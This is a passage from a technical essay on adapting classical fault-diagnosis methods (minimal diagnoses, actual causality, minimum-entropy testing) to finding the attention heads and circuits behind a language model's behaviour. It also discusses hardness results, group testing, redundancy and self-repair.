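| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 s and 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

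The certified search reaches 100% by construction, since it keeps only circuits it can prove robust. The low figures for the sampled search are more informative. On the digit network, four out of five circuits that matched the network on the sample images stopped matching it under some change of at most 0.01 per pixel. An explanation that blames the components of such a circuit might not apply to an almost identical image.

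How many of the sampled circuits count as robust depends on the standard. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the circuit keep the right answer ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73% of the sampled digit circuits were robust, with about five neurons each. Certified circuits remain correct but become less useful as the range of input changes they must withstand grows. For changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, none of the sampled circuits were robust under the original standard, but the certified ones had grown to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so they ruled out very few neurons as suspects.

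The blocking-set algorithm was tested on 50 digit images, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image took thousands of calls to the verifier, spread over 14 parallel workers. The hitting sets were never larger than the circuits from the greedy search, as expected from the theorem. In some runs the sizes matched, so the greedy circuits in those runs were as small as possible if the test is monotonic.

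In one case the algorithm returned an empty circuit, which was excluded. This result points to a weakness in the experiment. The replacement values came from images within 0.012 per pixel of the original, so a "removed" neuron probably kept nearly its normal value. This intervention is much gentler than ablation, so a small circuit can pass more easily.

### From image classifiers to language models

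Verification doesn't yet work on ordinary language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes Hadad and colleagues' method as limited to small models because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. The number of possible blocking sets also grows quickly. A model with 476 heads and feed-forward blocks has about 18 million sets of up to three components.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got further by changing the model. Somani took a variant of GPT-2 that was easier to verify, removed its normalization steps, replaced selected attention heads with short programs and retrained only the parts that read those programs' results. In the rebuilt model, a circuit of three edges correctly chose between a single and a double closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. A solver confirmed this and showed that each edge was necessary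 for some of the prompts. On the nearly identical task of choosing the right closing bracket, the extracted circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 heads. Somani notes that the proof applies to the rebuilt model and doesn't establish that the three-edge circuit is the smallest. An investigator can't use this method to diagnose a deployed model, since rebuilding might remove or move the fault.

Other research uses ordinary patching instead of proof. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists minimal diagnoses and neural circuits as examples of one general problem, finding every minimal set that suffices for an outcome. Tsui, Ye and colleagues trained a search program to propose circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with those 476 components, and rewarded it for each circuit that added something to the others found in the same batch. A circuit passed if replacing all activations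 outside it with those from another prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 20% of the change caused by patching every component.

The tasks were multiple-choice questions in ten school and university subjects. ACDC returned one circuit per subject, while the new method found an average of about nine. For three subjects that they show in full, the circuits had surprisingly little in common:

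| Subject | Circuits found | Components used by at least one | Components used by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 189 | 7 |
| Second | 10 | 230 | 15 |
| Third | 8 | 136 | 10 |

By the derivation above, each of the seven components shared by all 14 circuits would be a blocking set on its own. This would make a very short list of candidates, but it depends on the search having found every circuit. If it missed one that doesn't use a given component, altering that component might not stop the behavior. (That a behavior can have many different sufficient circuits causes further trouble for diagnosis, which a later section takes up.)

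The test isn't monotonic either. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that it can reject a larger version of a circuit it has accepted. They count only locally minimal circuits, which fail the test if any single component is removed. These circuits transferred poorly to new questions, averaging 0.38 on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than patching every component. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this dependence on the chosen examples with a different guarantee, that a circuit's components stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it.

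### Actual causes and responsibility

A list of minimal candidates doesn't show how strongly to blame each member. Philosophers and computer scientists use a theory of actual causality to address such questions, and Leopoldo Bertossi's *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* connects it to Reiter's theory of diagnosis.

The example circuit has two gates. An AND gate, A, receives inputs 1 and 0. An OR gate, O, receives A's output and a third input, which is 1. The circuit should output 1 but outputs 0. A fault in O is consistent with this output, but a fault in A alone is not, because a working OR gate with an input of 1 outputs 1 whatever A outputs.

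In Bertossi's terms, O is a counterfactual cause, since supposing O alone broken removes the contradiction. More generally, a component $c$ is an actual cause if there is a set $\Gamma$ of other components such that supposing $\Gamma$ broken leaves the contradiction in place, but supposing $\Gamma$ and $c$ broken removes it. $\Gamma$ is called a contingency set for $c$. The only candidate contingency set for A is {O}, but supposing O broken already removes the contradiction, so A is not a cause.

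The responsibility of an actual cause is

$$\text{Resp}(c) = \frac{1}{1 + |\Gamma|}$$

where $\Gamma$ is its smallest contingency set. O needs no help, so its responsibility is 1. A component that isn't an actual cause has a responsibility of 0.

Bertossi states that a component is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and that the other members of that diagnosis form its minimal contingency set. In the circuit of three multipliers and two adders, the minimal candidates were {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. A1 and M1 therefore have a responsibility of 1, and the other three have a responsibility of 1/2. Responsibility depends on how many other components must also be broken to explain the fault, and is not the probability that the component is broken.

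The result holds for weak fault models, in which every superset of a diagnosis is also a diagnosis. Monotonicity gives blocking sets the same property, so one can also apply responsibility to the harmful answer that needs either head A or both B and C. Each of these heads belongs to a minimal blocking set of two, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. But A can produce the answer alone, while B and C can only produce it together. Responsibility doesn't reflect this difference, so an investigator would want to look at the sufficient circuits as well.

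Interpretability researchers had already used something like a contingency set. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and Mary gave some milk to", where the next word should be "John". Several attention heads do similar jobs, so removing one may change little. To show that a head belongs in the circuit, the researchers looked for a set $K$ of other heads such that removing the head had a large effect once $K$ had been removed. For most heads, $K$ was the rest of the group doing the same job. This test has the same form as Bertossi's definition but doesn't require $K$ to be small.

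### What worst-case hardness means in practice

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many of these searches are. They analyzed multilayer perceptrons, which are layered networks that resemble the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, and treated each neuron as a component. They distinguished circuits that must match the network on one given input from circuits that must match it on every input.

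| Search | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| At most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most $k$ neurons that hit every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Easy | Open |

The third row is the search for a small blocking set, which Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit. They also prove that finding a small set of neurons to patch is hard. Limiting the number of layers or accepting a slightly oversized circuit doesn't make the hard searches easy. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within any fixed number of neurons, or any fixed percentage, of the smallest one.

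For one input, they leave open whether a subset-minimal circuit of any size can be found efficiently. If the test were monotonic, one greedy pass would find such a circuit. The classical counterpart, finding a single minimal candidate under a weak fault model, is easy because its test is monotonic.

Besides the search for quasi-minimal circuits, two other useful searches are easy. One is the patching version of that search, which finds a set of neurons that produce a target behavior when patched, along with one neuron in the set that the effect depends on. The other is for neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and to no example in a contrasting set. But as the previous section showed, a component that responds to a concept may not influence the answer.

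These results help explain ACDC's mixed record. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is unlikely to solve the hard problems because it runs in polynomial time, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit contains at least one part that matters and possibly many that don't. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops the requirement that a circuit be minimal, citing the hardness result.

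The search may still be feasible for a particular trained network, because a worst-case result means only that no efficient algorithm works on every network. Finding the smallest diagnosis of an electronic circuit is also NP-hard, yet the SAT translation of Metodi and colleagues found such diagnoses quickly on the benchmark circuits. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete searches in the table allow the same kind of translation. The search for a sufficient circuit that works on every input does not, because it is probably harder than any problem in NP.

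There are still reasons to expect less success with neural networks. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest that trained networks lack a structure that would make these searches easy. Each check also takes far longer. Hadad and colleagues needed about ten minutes for a single pass over 31 neurons, or roughly 20 seconds per neuron. Ordinary patching is fast enough to use on a language model, but it checks only the prompts the investigator has chosen.

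Their most practical result may be about redundancy, meaning whether the output survives the removal of any group of up to $k$ suspects. Checking this is hard in general but manageable for a single input when the list of suspects is short, because one can try every combination. Wang and colleagues ended up with ten features in their study of GPT-4o, which makes 1,024 combinations per prompt. Trying them all would reveal every minimal combination of those ten whose removal stops the bad answer, without assuming monotonicity, but would miss any combination that includes a feature the ranking had already discarded.

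## Which measurement or intervention should come next?

Trying every combination is feasible with ten suspects but not with a thousand, so an investigator has to decide which test to run first. De Kleer and Williams's General Diagnostic Engine calculates how much each possible measurement can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the fault, and proposes the one with the largest expected reduction.

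### The minimum-entropy rule

The program starts with a probability for each candidate, calculated from the failure rates of the components. After a reading $x = v$, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$p(C \mid x = v) = \frac{p(x = v \mid C)\; p(C)}{p(x = v)}$$

Here $p(x = v \mid C)$ is 1 if candidate $C$ predicts the value $v$, 0 if it predicts another value, and $1/m$ if it predicts none of the $m$ possible values.

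Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates:

$$H = -\sum_C p(C) \ln p(C)$$

It is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The engineer doesn't know in advance what a measurement will show, so the program averages the entropy over the possible readings:

$$H_e(x) = \sum_v p(x = v)\, H(\text{candidates} \mid x = v)$$

It then proposes the measurement with the lowest $H_e$. If every candidate predicts a definite value for $x$, the expected reduction $H - H_e(x)$ equals the entropy of the reading, so the best point to measure is the one whose value is hardest to predict. Measuring a point is useless if all the candidates predict the same value there.

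De Kleer and Williams score each measurement as 1 minus the expected reduction, so lower scores are better. A score of 1 means that the engineer would learn nothing from the measurement. A measurement that splits the probability evenly between two outcomes scores $1 - \ln 2$, or about 0.31. They look only one measurement ahead, because comparing sequences of measurements would take too much computation.

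### Four inverters in a row

One example is a chain of four inverters, A, B, C and D, each with a 1% chance of being broken. The input is 1, so the output should also be 1, but it is 0. Most likely exactly one inverter is broken, and each is about equally likely to be the broken one. An engineer can measure the wire after A, after B or after C.

| Situation | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
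| Output is wrong | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Output is wrong, and A has a 2.5% chance of being broken | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Output is right | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the first row, the middle wire is the best one to measure. A wrong value there means the fault is in A or B, and a right value means it is in C or D, so one more reading usually identifies the faulty component. Measuring the wire after A would split the suspects less evenly, one against three. If a chain has a single fault that is equally likely to be in any component, the rule is therefore bisection, and a chain of 1,024 inverters would need about ten readings.

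In the second row, the rule improves on bisection. A now has nearly half the total probability, so the wire after A divides the probability most evenly, although it divides the inverters unevenly. In the third row, a fault could be present only if a second fault cancelled it, which is so unlikely that no measurement would be very useful.

### The likeliest candidate can be wrong

In the circuit of three multipliers and two adders, the readings $F = 10$ and $G = 12$ give a 48% probability that only adder A1 is broken and a 48% probability that only multiplier M1 is. The best point to measure next is $X$, the output of M1, which scores 0.28, compared with 0.94 for $Y$ and 0.97 for $Z$ (lower is better). If A1 is broken, $X$ is 6. If M1 is broken, $X$ must be 4 to explain $F$. In both cases $Y$ and $Z$ are 6, so measuring them would barely help distinguish the two faults.

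The engineer measures $X$ and gets 6, which raises the probability of {A1} to 94%. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches some threshold, such as 90%. Stopping here would blame A1, which works. In their example, M2's output is too low by 2 and A2's is too high by 2, so the errors cancel at $G$. At this point the true candidate, {A2, M2}, has a probability of about 1%, and the best remaining measurement, $Y$, has a score of 0.90 (lower is better). If the engineer measures $Y$ anyway, the result is 4, which proves that M2 is broken. Measuring $Z$ then raises the probability of {A2, M2} to 97%.

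De Kleer and Williams advise a higher threshold where a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. The probabilities also depend on the failure rates supplied at the start. A chip manufacturer can estimate these rates from experience, but nobody has them for attention heads.

### Larger circuits

The rule needs a list of candidates, which can be far too long for a large circuit. Siddiqi and Huang (2011), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction*, timed a teaching version of the General Diagnostic Engine that lists every minimal candidate. It took an average of two seconds to find a single fault in 13-gate circuits and 48 minutes in 17-gate circuits.

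Their own program avoids the list by translating the circuit and its failure probabilities into a logical form from which it can quickly calculate how likely any gate is to be broken and any wire is to carry a 1. They first had it measure the wire with the most uncertain value. This worked badly because a large circuit has a huge number of improbable candidates, which together can make a wire look uncertain when it has little to do with the real fault. Picking the gate most likely to be broken and then measuring the most uncertain of that gate's wires worked much better.

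They also grouped gates. If every path from a set of gates to the outputs passes through one gate, the program treats the whole set as one component and checks the individual gates only if that component turns out to be faulty. The table gives the average number of measurements for a circuit of 546 gates.

| Method | One fault | Two faults | Five faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 327 | 366 | 437 |
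| Most uncertain wire | 83 | 91 | 204 |
| Most uncertain wire of the likeliest gate | 34 | 15 | 19 |
| The same, with grouped gates | 9 | 8 | 14 |

For comparison, bisecting 546 equally likely suspects would take about nine readings. Grouping doesn't always reduce the count. On a circuit of 160 gates, it increased the average for single faults from 7 to 15. Its main benefit is making larger circuits manageable. With some gates duplicated to create more groups, the program solved 157 of 300 tests on the largest benchmark circuit, which has 3,512 gates. The program failed on one smaller circuit of 2,416 gates because grouping still left 1,456 components.

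A transformer probably resembles that last circuit. Almost any component can affect any later one, so few have a single exit through which all their influence must pass. An investigator can still group heads by layer, but a layer doesn't contain the effects of its heads the way one of these groups contains the effects of its gates.

### What is expensive in a network

In a circuit, the engineer pays for each reading. In a network, one run of the software can record every activation, so there is no need to decide which to read first. But these readings don't eliminate suspects the way a reading of $X$ does, because no rule states what a head's output should have been. To learn whether a head matters, the investigator has to intervene and score the output. The cost is roughly

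$$\text{interventions} \times \text{prompts} \times \text{answers per prompt}$$

and each answer may take hundreds of passes through the network, one for every token, followed by a judge's score.

Randomness in the answers adds to this cost. When a candidate no longer determines the result of a test, the expected gain in information from intervening on a set of components $S$ becomes

$$I(S) = H(y) - \sum_C p(C)\, H(y \mid C)$$

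where $y$ is the scored output. The second term is the part of the uncertainty that is only noise. In the inverter chain it was essentially zero.

Randomness in a language model's answers can greatly reduce how much an investigator learns from each test. Suppose a model gives bad answers 30% of the time, and would do so 5% of the time with the responsible component disabled. The investigator disables half of the suspects and reads one answer. If that answer reliably showed whether the responsible component was in the disabled half, it would provide one bit of information, enough to halve the list. At these rates it provides only 0.085 bits on average, so the investigator needs at least a dozen answers to learn as much. Scoring the probability of a fixed bad answer, as Nadaf did, avoids random sampling and needs only one pass per prompt, but the relative probabilities of two prepared answers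 may not reflect what the model usually writes.

### Why halving the heads can fail

Group testing means testing many components at once. An investigator could find one responsible attention head among 1,024 in ten tests by ablating 512 of them, checking whether the bad behavior stops, and repeating the process on whichever half contains the responsible head.

A model without half of its heads would probably not produce sensible text at all. The bad behavior would then stop whichever half the investigator removed, so the result would not help locate the cause. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends ablating only 1% to 5% of heads at a time, because removing too many damages the whole model and hides the contribution of each head.

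Testing small groups makes each test less informative. If one of 1,024 heads is responsible, a reliable test of 512 heads provides one bit of information, while a test of 20 provides 0.14 bits. Testing groups of 20 one after another and then bisecting the group containing the responsible head would take about 30 tests on average, while bisecting from the start would take ten.

Some of the damage comes from using zero as the replacement value, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead uses the constant that harms the model's performance least, so that the measured damage reflects the missing information and not an unusual replacement value.

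Patching from a reference run disrupts the model even less. If a matched prompt produces a good answer, replacing more and more heads with their values from that run should move the model toward the good answer, not toward gibberish. This makes it practical to patch larger groups. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) patches large sets of heads first and then progressively smaller ones, which gave better results on all three of its models than patching single heads throughout.

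Patching doesn't remove the problem entirely, because mixing activations from two runs usually creates a state that no single prompt would produce. It also misses any head that does the same thing in both runs.

### Finding several heads with small random groups

Bair and colleagues found a way to use small groups efficiently, borrowed from compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. They wanted to find the attention heads on which a capability depends, such as solving math problems. Their method has three steps:

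1. Choose many random groups of heads, called masks, so that each head appears in about the same number of them.
2. For each mask, set the outputs of its heads to zero and record the model's accuracy on a sample of questions.
3. Use regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the changes in accuracy.

If accuracy is always low when a mask includes head 7, whatever else the mask includes, the regression blames head 7. In symbols, $y$ lists the measured accuracies for $M$ masks, $\Phi$ is a table with a 1 wherever a mask removes a head, and $x$ lists the unknown effects of the heads. The regression, called Lasso, finds

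$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

where $\beta_0$ is the model's accuracy with no heads removed. The last term penalizes the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

The method makes two assumptions. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task. Additivity means that the effect of removing several heads is approximately the sum of their separate effects. (The next section covers cases where additivity fails.) If both hold, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$ for $k$ important heads out of $N$. With 1,024 heads and five important ones,

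$$5 \log_2 \frac{1024}{5} \approx 38$$

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theory leaves out a constant factor and real measurements are noisy. Bair and colleagues used 100 or 200 masks.

They compared this with two simpler searches on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 1,024 heads. The one-shot search removes each head separately and picks the five whose removal does the most harm. The greedy search removes the head whose removal does the most harm, tests the remaining heads again, and repeats this until it has removed five. The table shows how removing the five chosen heads affects performance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on four general tests.

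| Search | Evaluations | Change in math accuracy (points) | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| One-shot | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Masks with purely random membership | 200 | −39.5 | −1.9 |
| Masks with balanced membership | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

The claimed saving of up to 50 times is relative to the greedy search, which found a set of heads whose removal did more damage. Compared with the one-shot search, the saving is about ten times for an equally good set. Across six Llama and Qwen models, removing five heads lowered math accuracy by 23 to 60 points and general accuracy by at most about one point. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its math accuracy by only 6 points.

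These counts leave out the evaluations needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three group sizes and keeping the combination that finds the most damaging heads. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than removing each head once. The method therefore saves evaluations only if the user already knows good settings or can reuse masks between runs.

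The list of heads is also less reliable than the drop in accuracy suggests. With 100 masks that each remove 2% of the heads, each head is removed only about twice, always along with some 19 others. On average, only a third of the top five heads from the one-shot search were among the five that this method chose. With 300 masks, the figure rose to just over half. Two heads, number 21 in layer 16 and number 13 in layer 15, account for most of the effect. Removing just those two lowers accuracy by 35 points, and the other three places on the list are mostly guesses. Other researchers had already found that these two heads attend to the first and second numbers in an arithmetic problem.

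*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a similar result with random groups of attention heads. A first pass used 256 masks of 32 heads each, and a second used 1,024 masks of 8 heads to limit the general damage. The two passes recovered the dominant head for arithmetic in one model and for questions about digits in another, but not all of the top-five sets found by testing heads directly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 heads, so the second pass saved nothing over testing each head once.

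### Would it find the cause of misbehavior?

Of the capabilities Bair and colleagues studied, swearing is the closest to misbehavior. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced the number of swear words it produced by 80% and lowered its general accuracy by half a point. This is encouraging, but the test had only 12 prompts, and the experimenters had already used half of them to find the heads. On some other models, the result varied by 25 to 30 points between repetitions.

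The method can also find attention heads that the model needs for any task. Removing head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B cut math accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2%, but it also made the model repeat sentences. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and exclude them. A search for the cause of harmful answers would need to exclude them too, because removing one could stop the harmful answers just by making the model repeat itself.

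Their results on hazardous knowledge are less encouraging. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For Llama-3.1-8B, no search found a small set of heads whose removal greatly reduced accuracy, and removing the best five lowered it by about three points at most. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. However, removing that head had the same effect on a general knowledge test with the same format, so the head probably handles multiple-choice questions rather than dangerous knowledge. Without the second test, an investigator would have attributed the drop in accuracy to a loss of dangerous knowledge.

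The assumption that only a few heads are responsible fails for other behaviors too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how a model detects that experimenters have injected a concept into its activations. Ablating entire attention layers had little effect on this ability, which suggests that it depends on redundant circuits or mainly on feed-forward blocks. In such a case, regression on groups of heads would probably still produce a list of heads, but one with very little meaning.

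### Searching by layer, or ranking first

In *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025) got a form of bisection to work by adding to the activations of attention heads instead of removing the heads. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether spacecraft designs met written requirements, and it answered yes far too often. For each head, they computed the average difference between its activations on examples with and without the behavior they wanted. They then added a multiple of each head's difference to its activations, changing all the heads in one layer at a time. When changing a layer affected the answers enough, they split its heads into halves, tested each half, and kept splitting for as long as this worked.

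With 32 layers of 32 heads, this takes 32 tests for the layers. Narrowing a promising layer down to single heads takes ten more tests if only one half passes each time, and up to 62 if both halves keep passing. Each test also involves adjusting the strength of the intervention, so the number of runs is higher. The search ended at head 24 of layer 14. When Darm and colleagues steered that head and took a majority vote of six answers, every requirement the model labeled as met was met, compared with 57% before. But the model correctly labeled only 7% of the met requirements, down from 95%. The search found a head that can make the model output "no", but this doesn't show that the head had been causing it to output "yes". This kind of bisection can also miss a head if the others in its group cancel its effect.

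The usual alternative is to rank all the components using little compute and test only the highest-ranked ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes using attribution patching this way. The table compares the approaches for 1,024 heads and 100 prompts, assuming each prompt can be scored in one pass.

| Approach | Approximate passes through the network | Main way it can miss a responsible head |
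|---|---|---|
| Read every activation | 100 | Gives no effects at all |
| Attribution, then patching the top 50 | 5,300 | The estimate for the head is too low |
| Search by layer, one promising layer | 4,200 to 9,400, before adjusting strengths | Other heads in the group cancel its effect |
| 100 random masks | 10,000, before choosing settings | Too many heads matter, or their effects don't add |
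| Patch each head | 102,400 | Another head compensates |

Ranking heads before patching them takes little compute, but patching every head is also feasible when one pass per prompt is enough. Patching each of the 2.1 million features in the GPT-4o study on 100 prompts would take 210 million passes, so some kind of ranking is necessary.

Another approach avoids interventions during the search. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the connections between components by regression on their activations, which take little compute to record. But two components can vary together because both respond to a third, so an investigator would still need interventions to confirm that one affects the other.

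### Choosing each test in light of the last

None of the approaches in the table uses the minimum-entropy rule. Bair and colleagues choose all their masks before seeing any results, and the search by layer splits according to a fixed plan. Other methods let earlier results influence the next test, but they use a different criterion.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) scores each neuron by the average effect of removing it from many subsets of the network. Calculating this exactly would take far too many tests, so the method estimates it from samples and keeps a range of plausible values for each neuron. To find the top $k$ neurons, it continues sampling only those whose range includes the $k$-th largest estimate. Skipping the rest makes the search almost ten times faster. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses this rule. Like minimum entropy, the rule concentrates tests where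 the answer is in doubt, but it ranks individual neurons rather than comparing competing explanations of a symptom.

JuntaLearner, a method from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, adapts its choice of which groups of heads to patch. It gives each head a score that determines how often that head is included in a group, and after each round it raises the scores of heads in groups that had large effects. The number of rounds doesn't have to grow with the number of heads. On GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the heads it ranked highest had larger effects on the target task, and did less damage to other tasks, than those chosen by standard attribution methods. But it favors groups with large effects even when the investigator already knows they matter and would learn nothing new from patching them. The classical rule instead favors tests with uncertain results.

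*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent method closest to the classical rule. The method starts with a set of possible causal models that all fit the observations. It chooses an intervention on which they disagree, performs it on the real system, and discards every model that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining models agree about every intervention up to a set cost. By default, it picks the lowest-cost intervention that separates at least two models. The paper also tests choosing by expected information per unit of cost, and both rules reached correct conclusions, though at different costs. When each intervention has two possible results and there are $n$ groups of models to distinguish, no method can guarantee success with fewer than $\log_2 n$ interventions,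 the same limit as for bisection.

They applied this method to small image classifiers trained on pictures of digits in which the ink color corresponded to the size of the digit. A network could classify such pictures without error using either shape or color. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to determine which one each network used.

No published method appears to choose interventions inside a language model by expected information gain over competing diagnoses. An investigator could take the starting probabilities from attribution scores and calculate $I(S)$ for a few thousand possible sets. It would be harder to list candidate diagnoses that predict what each intervention will do. In a circuit, those predictions follow from the rules for the working parts. For a language model, the investigator would have to assume something like additivity, and the choice of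 tests would depend on that assumption.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested their method on some networks that bypassed an internal unit every candidate model relied on, so none of the candidates was correct. The method could still finish and certify a false answer about interventions on that unit, with no sign of error. Running 20 random interventions afterward exposed 69% of these false certificates.

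## What happens when several causes act together or hide one another?

In the double fault from the previous section, multiplier M2's output is 2 too low and adder A2's is 2 too high, so the errors cancel at $G$. De Kleer and Williams's program gave the wrong candidate, {A1}, a probability of 94% before two more readings pointed to {A2, M2}.

An engineer who stops at 94% will replace A1, which works, but will quickly see the mistake because $F$ will still read 10. A correct but incomplete repair is more confusing. Replacing M2 alone brings $F$ up to 12, but it also raises $G$ from 12 to 14, because nothing now cancels A2's error. The engineer might well conclude that the new multiplier is defective. Testing $G$ on other inputs beforehand wouldn't have helped, because M2 is always 2 too low and A2 always 2 too high, so $G$ is right for every input.

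Stopping at 94% is still a reasonable bet if the failure rates are accurate and components fail independently. After a repair, though, the engineer should test every output, including the ones that looked right before. (Overlapping bugs in the software around a model cause similar trouble, as a later section describes.)

### When either head is enough

Redundancy can also hide a cause. Suppose attention heads A and B can each produce the same harmful answer without the other. Ablating either head alone changes nothing because the other still produces the answer, so an investigator who tests one head at a time will conclude that neither is a cause. The only minimal blocking set is the pair, so a repair has to alter both heads.

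Methods that ablate random groups of heads will sometimes remove both, but not often. Let $a$ be 1 if a test removes A and 0 if it doesn't, let $b$ be the same for B, and let $p$ be the chance that a test removes any given head. The misbehavior then has the score

$$y = 1 - ab$$

Removing A lowers this score by $b$, which averages $p$. At $p = 0.1$, a linear method therefore measures a tenth of the effect of removing the pair. With three interchangeable heads, it would measure a hundredth.

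If the answer requires both heads, the score is $y = (1-a)(1-b)$. Removing A now lowers the score by $1-b$, or 0.9 on average, so both heads are easy to find. In the table, an effect of 1 means the misbehavior stops completely.

| Relation between A and B | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Average effect of one head at $p = 0.1$ | Minimal repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | {A, B} |
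| The answer requires both (AND) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | {A} or {B} |
| Their effects add | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | {A, B} |

(The responsibility scores described earlier are 1/2 for each head in the OR case and 1 for each in the AND case.)

The Lasso method of Bair and colleagues assumes the third row and treats any interaction between heads as noise. Because each mask removes only a small group of heads, redundant pairs are very hard to detect. With 100 masks that each remove 2% of the heads, the expected number of masks that remove both A and B is 0.04, so in about 96% of such experiments no mask would remove the pair. Removing more heads per mask (a larger $p$) would help, but removing many at once damages the whole model.

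Attribution patching has the same weakness. Its gradient measures the effect of a small change to one head while the other stays intact, so the gradient is zero when the two heads are perfectly redundant.

### Sorting connections into AND, OR and additive

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to tell these relations apart by intervening in two directions. Noising, the usual direction, starts from a run that shows the behavior and replaces activations with ones from a run that doesn't. Denoising starts from the run without the behavior and inserts activations from the run with it.

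If either of two attention heads is enough to produce a harmful answer, inserting one head's activation from the harmful run into a good run (denoising) will produce that answer, so denoising tests identify both heads. Noising one head at a time in the harmful run identifies neither, because the other head still produces the answer. If the answer requires both heads, noising either one removes it, so noising tests identify both, while denoising one at a time has no effect.

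A greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better on redundant connections than testing each one separately. If there are two, it deletes the first one it tests because the second still works, then keeps the second because no backup remains. Which connection it keeps depends only on the order of the search. Gradient-based estimates under noising don't find either connection.

Chen and colleagues run each search twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. They tested this on GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

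The OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, and the AND connections usually came from components with different functions. This pattern is consistent with the OR connections being backups for each other. Additive connections contributed the most to the output, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone using a linear method.

The combined search also gave more stable results. The researchers repeated each search 30 times with different random seeds, keeping 1,000 connections each time. In the indirect-object task, the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. On this task, two ACDC circuits found by noising differed, on average, by about 22 more connections than two found by the combined search. For a method that learns which connections to keep, the same gap was about 90 connections.

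The classification works only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size. Otherwise, additive connections that just miss the cutoff in one search look like AND or OR. The three relations also leave out parts that oppose each other, as M2 and A2 do, and such parts are common in language models.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components partly restore a model's output after an ablation. Researchers first described it in 2022, in the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for the indirect-object task. Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Eight others, called backup name movers, contribute more when an experimenter removes the first three.

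Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the other name. With the three name movers removed, the margin is still 2.29, and the backups' combined contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowers the margin by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response causes much of the recovery.

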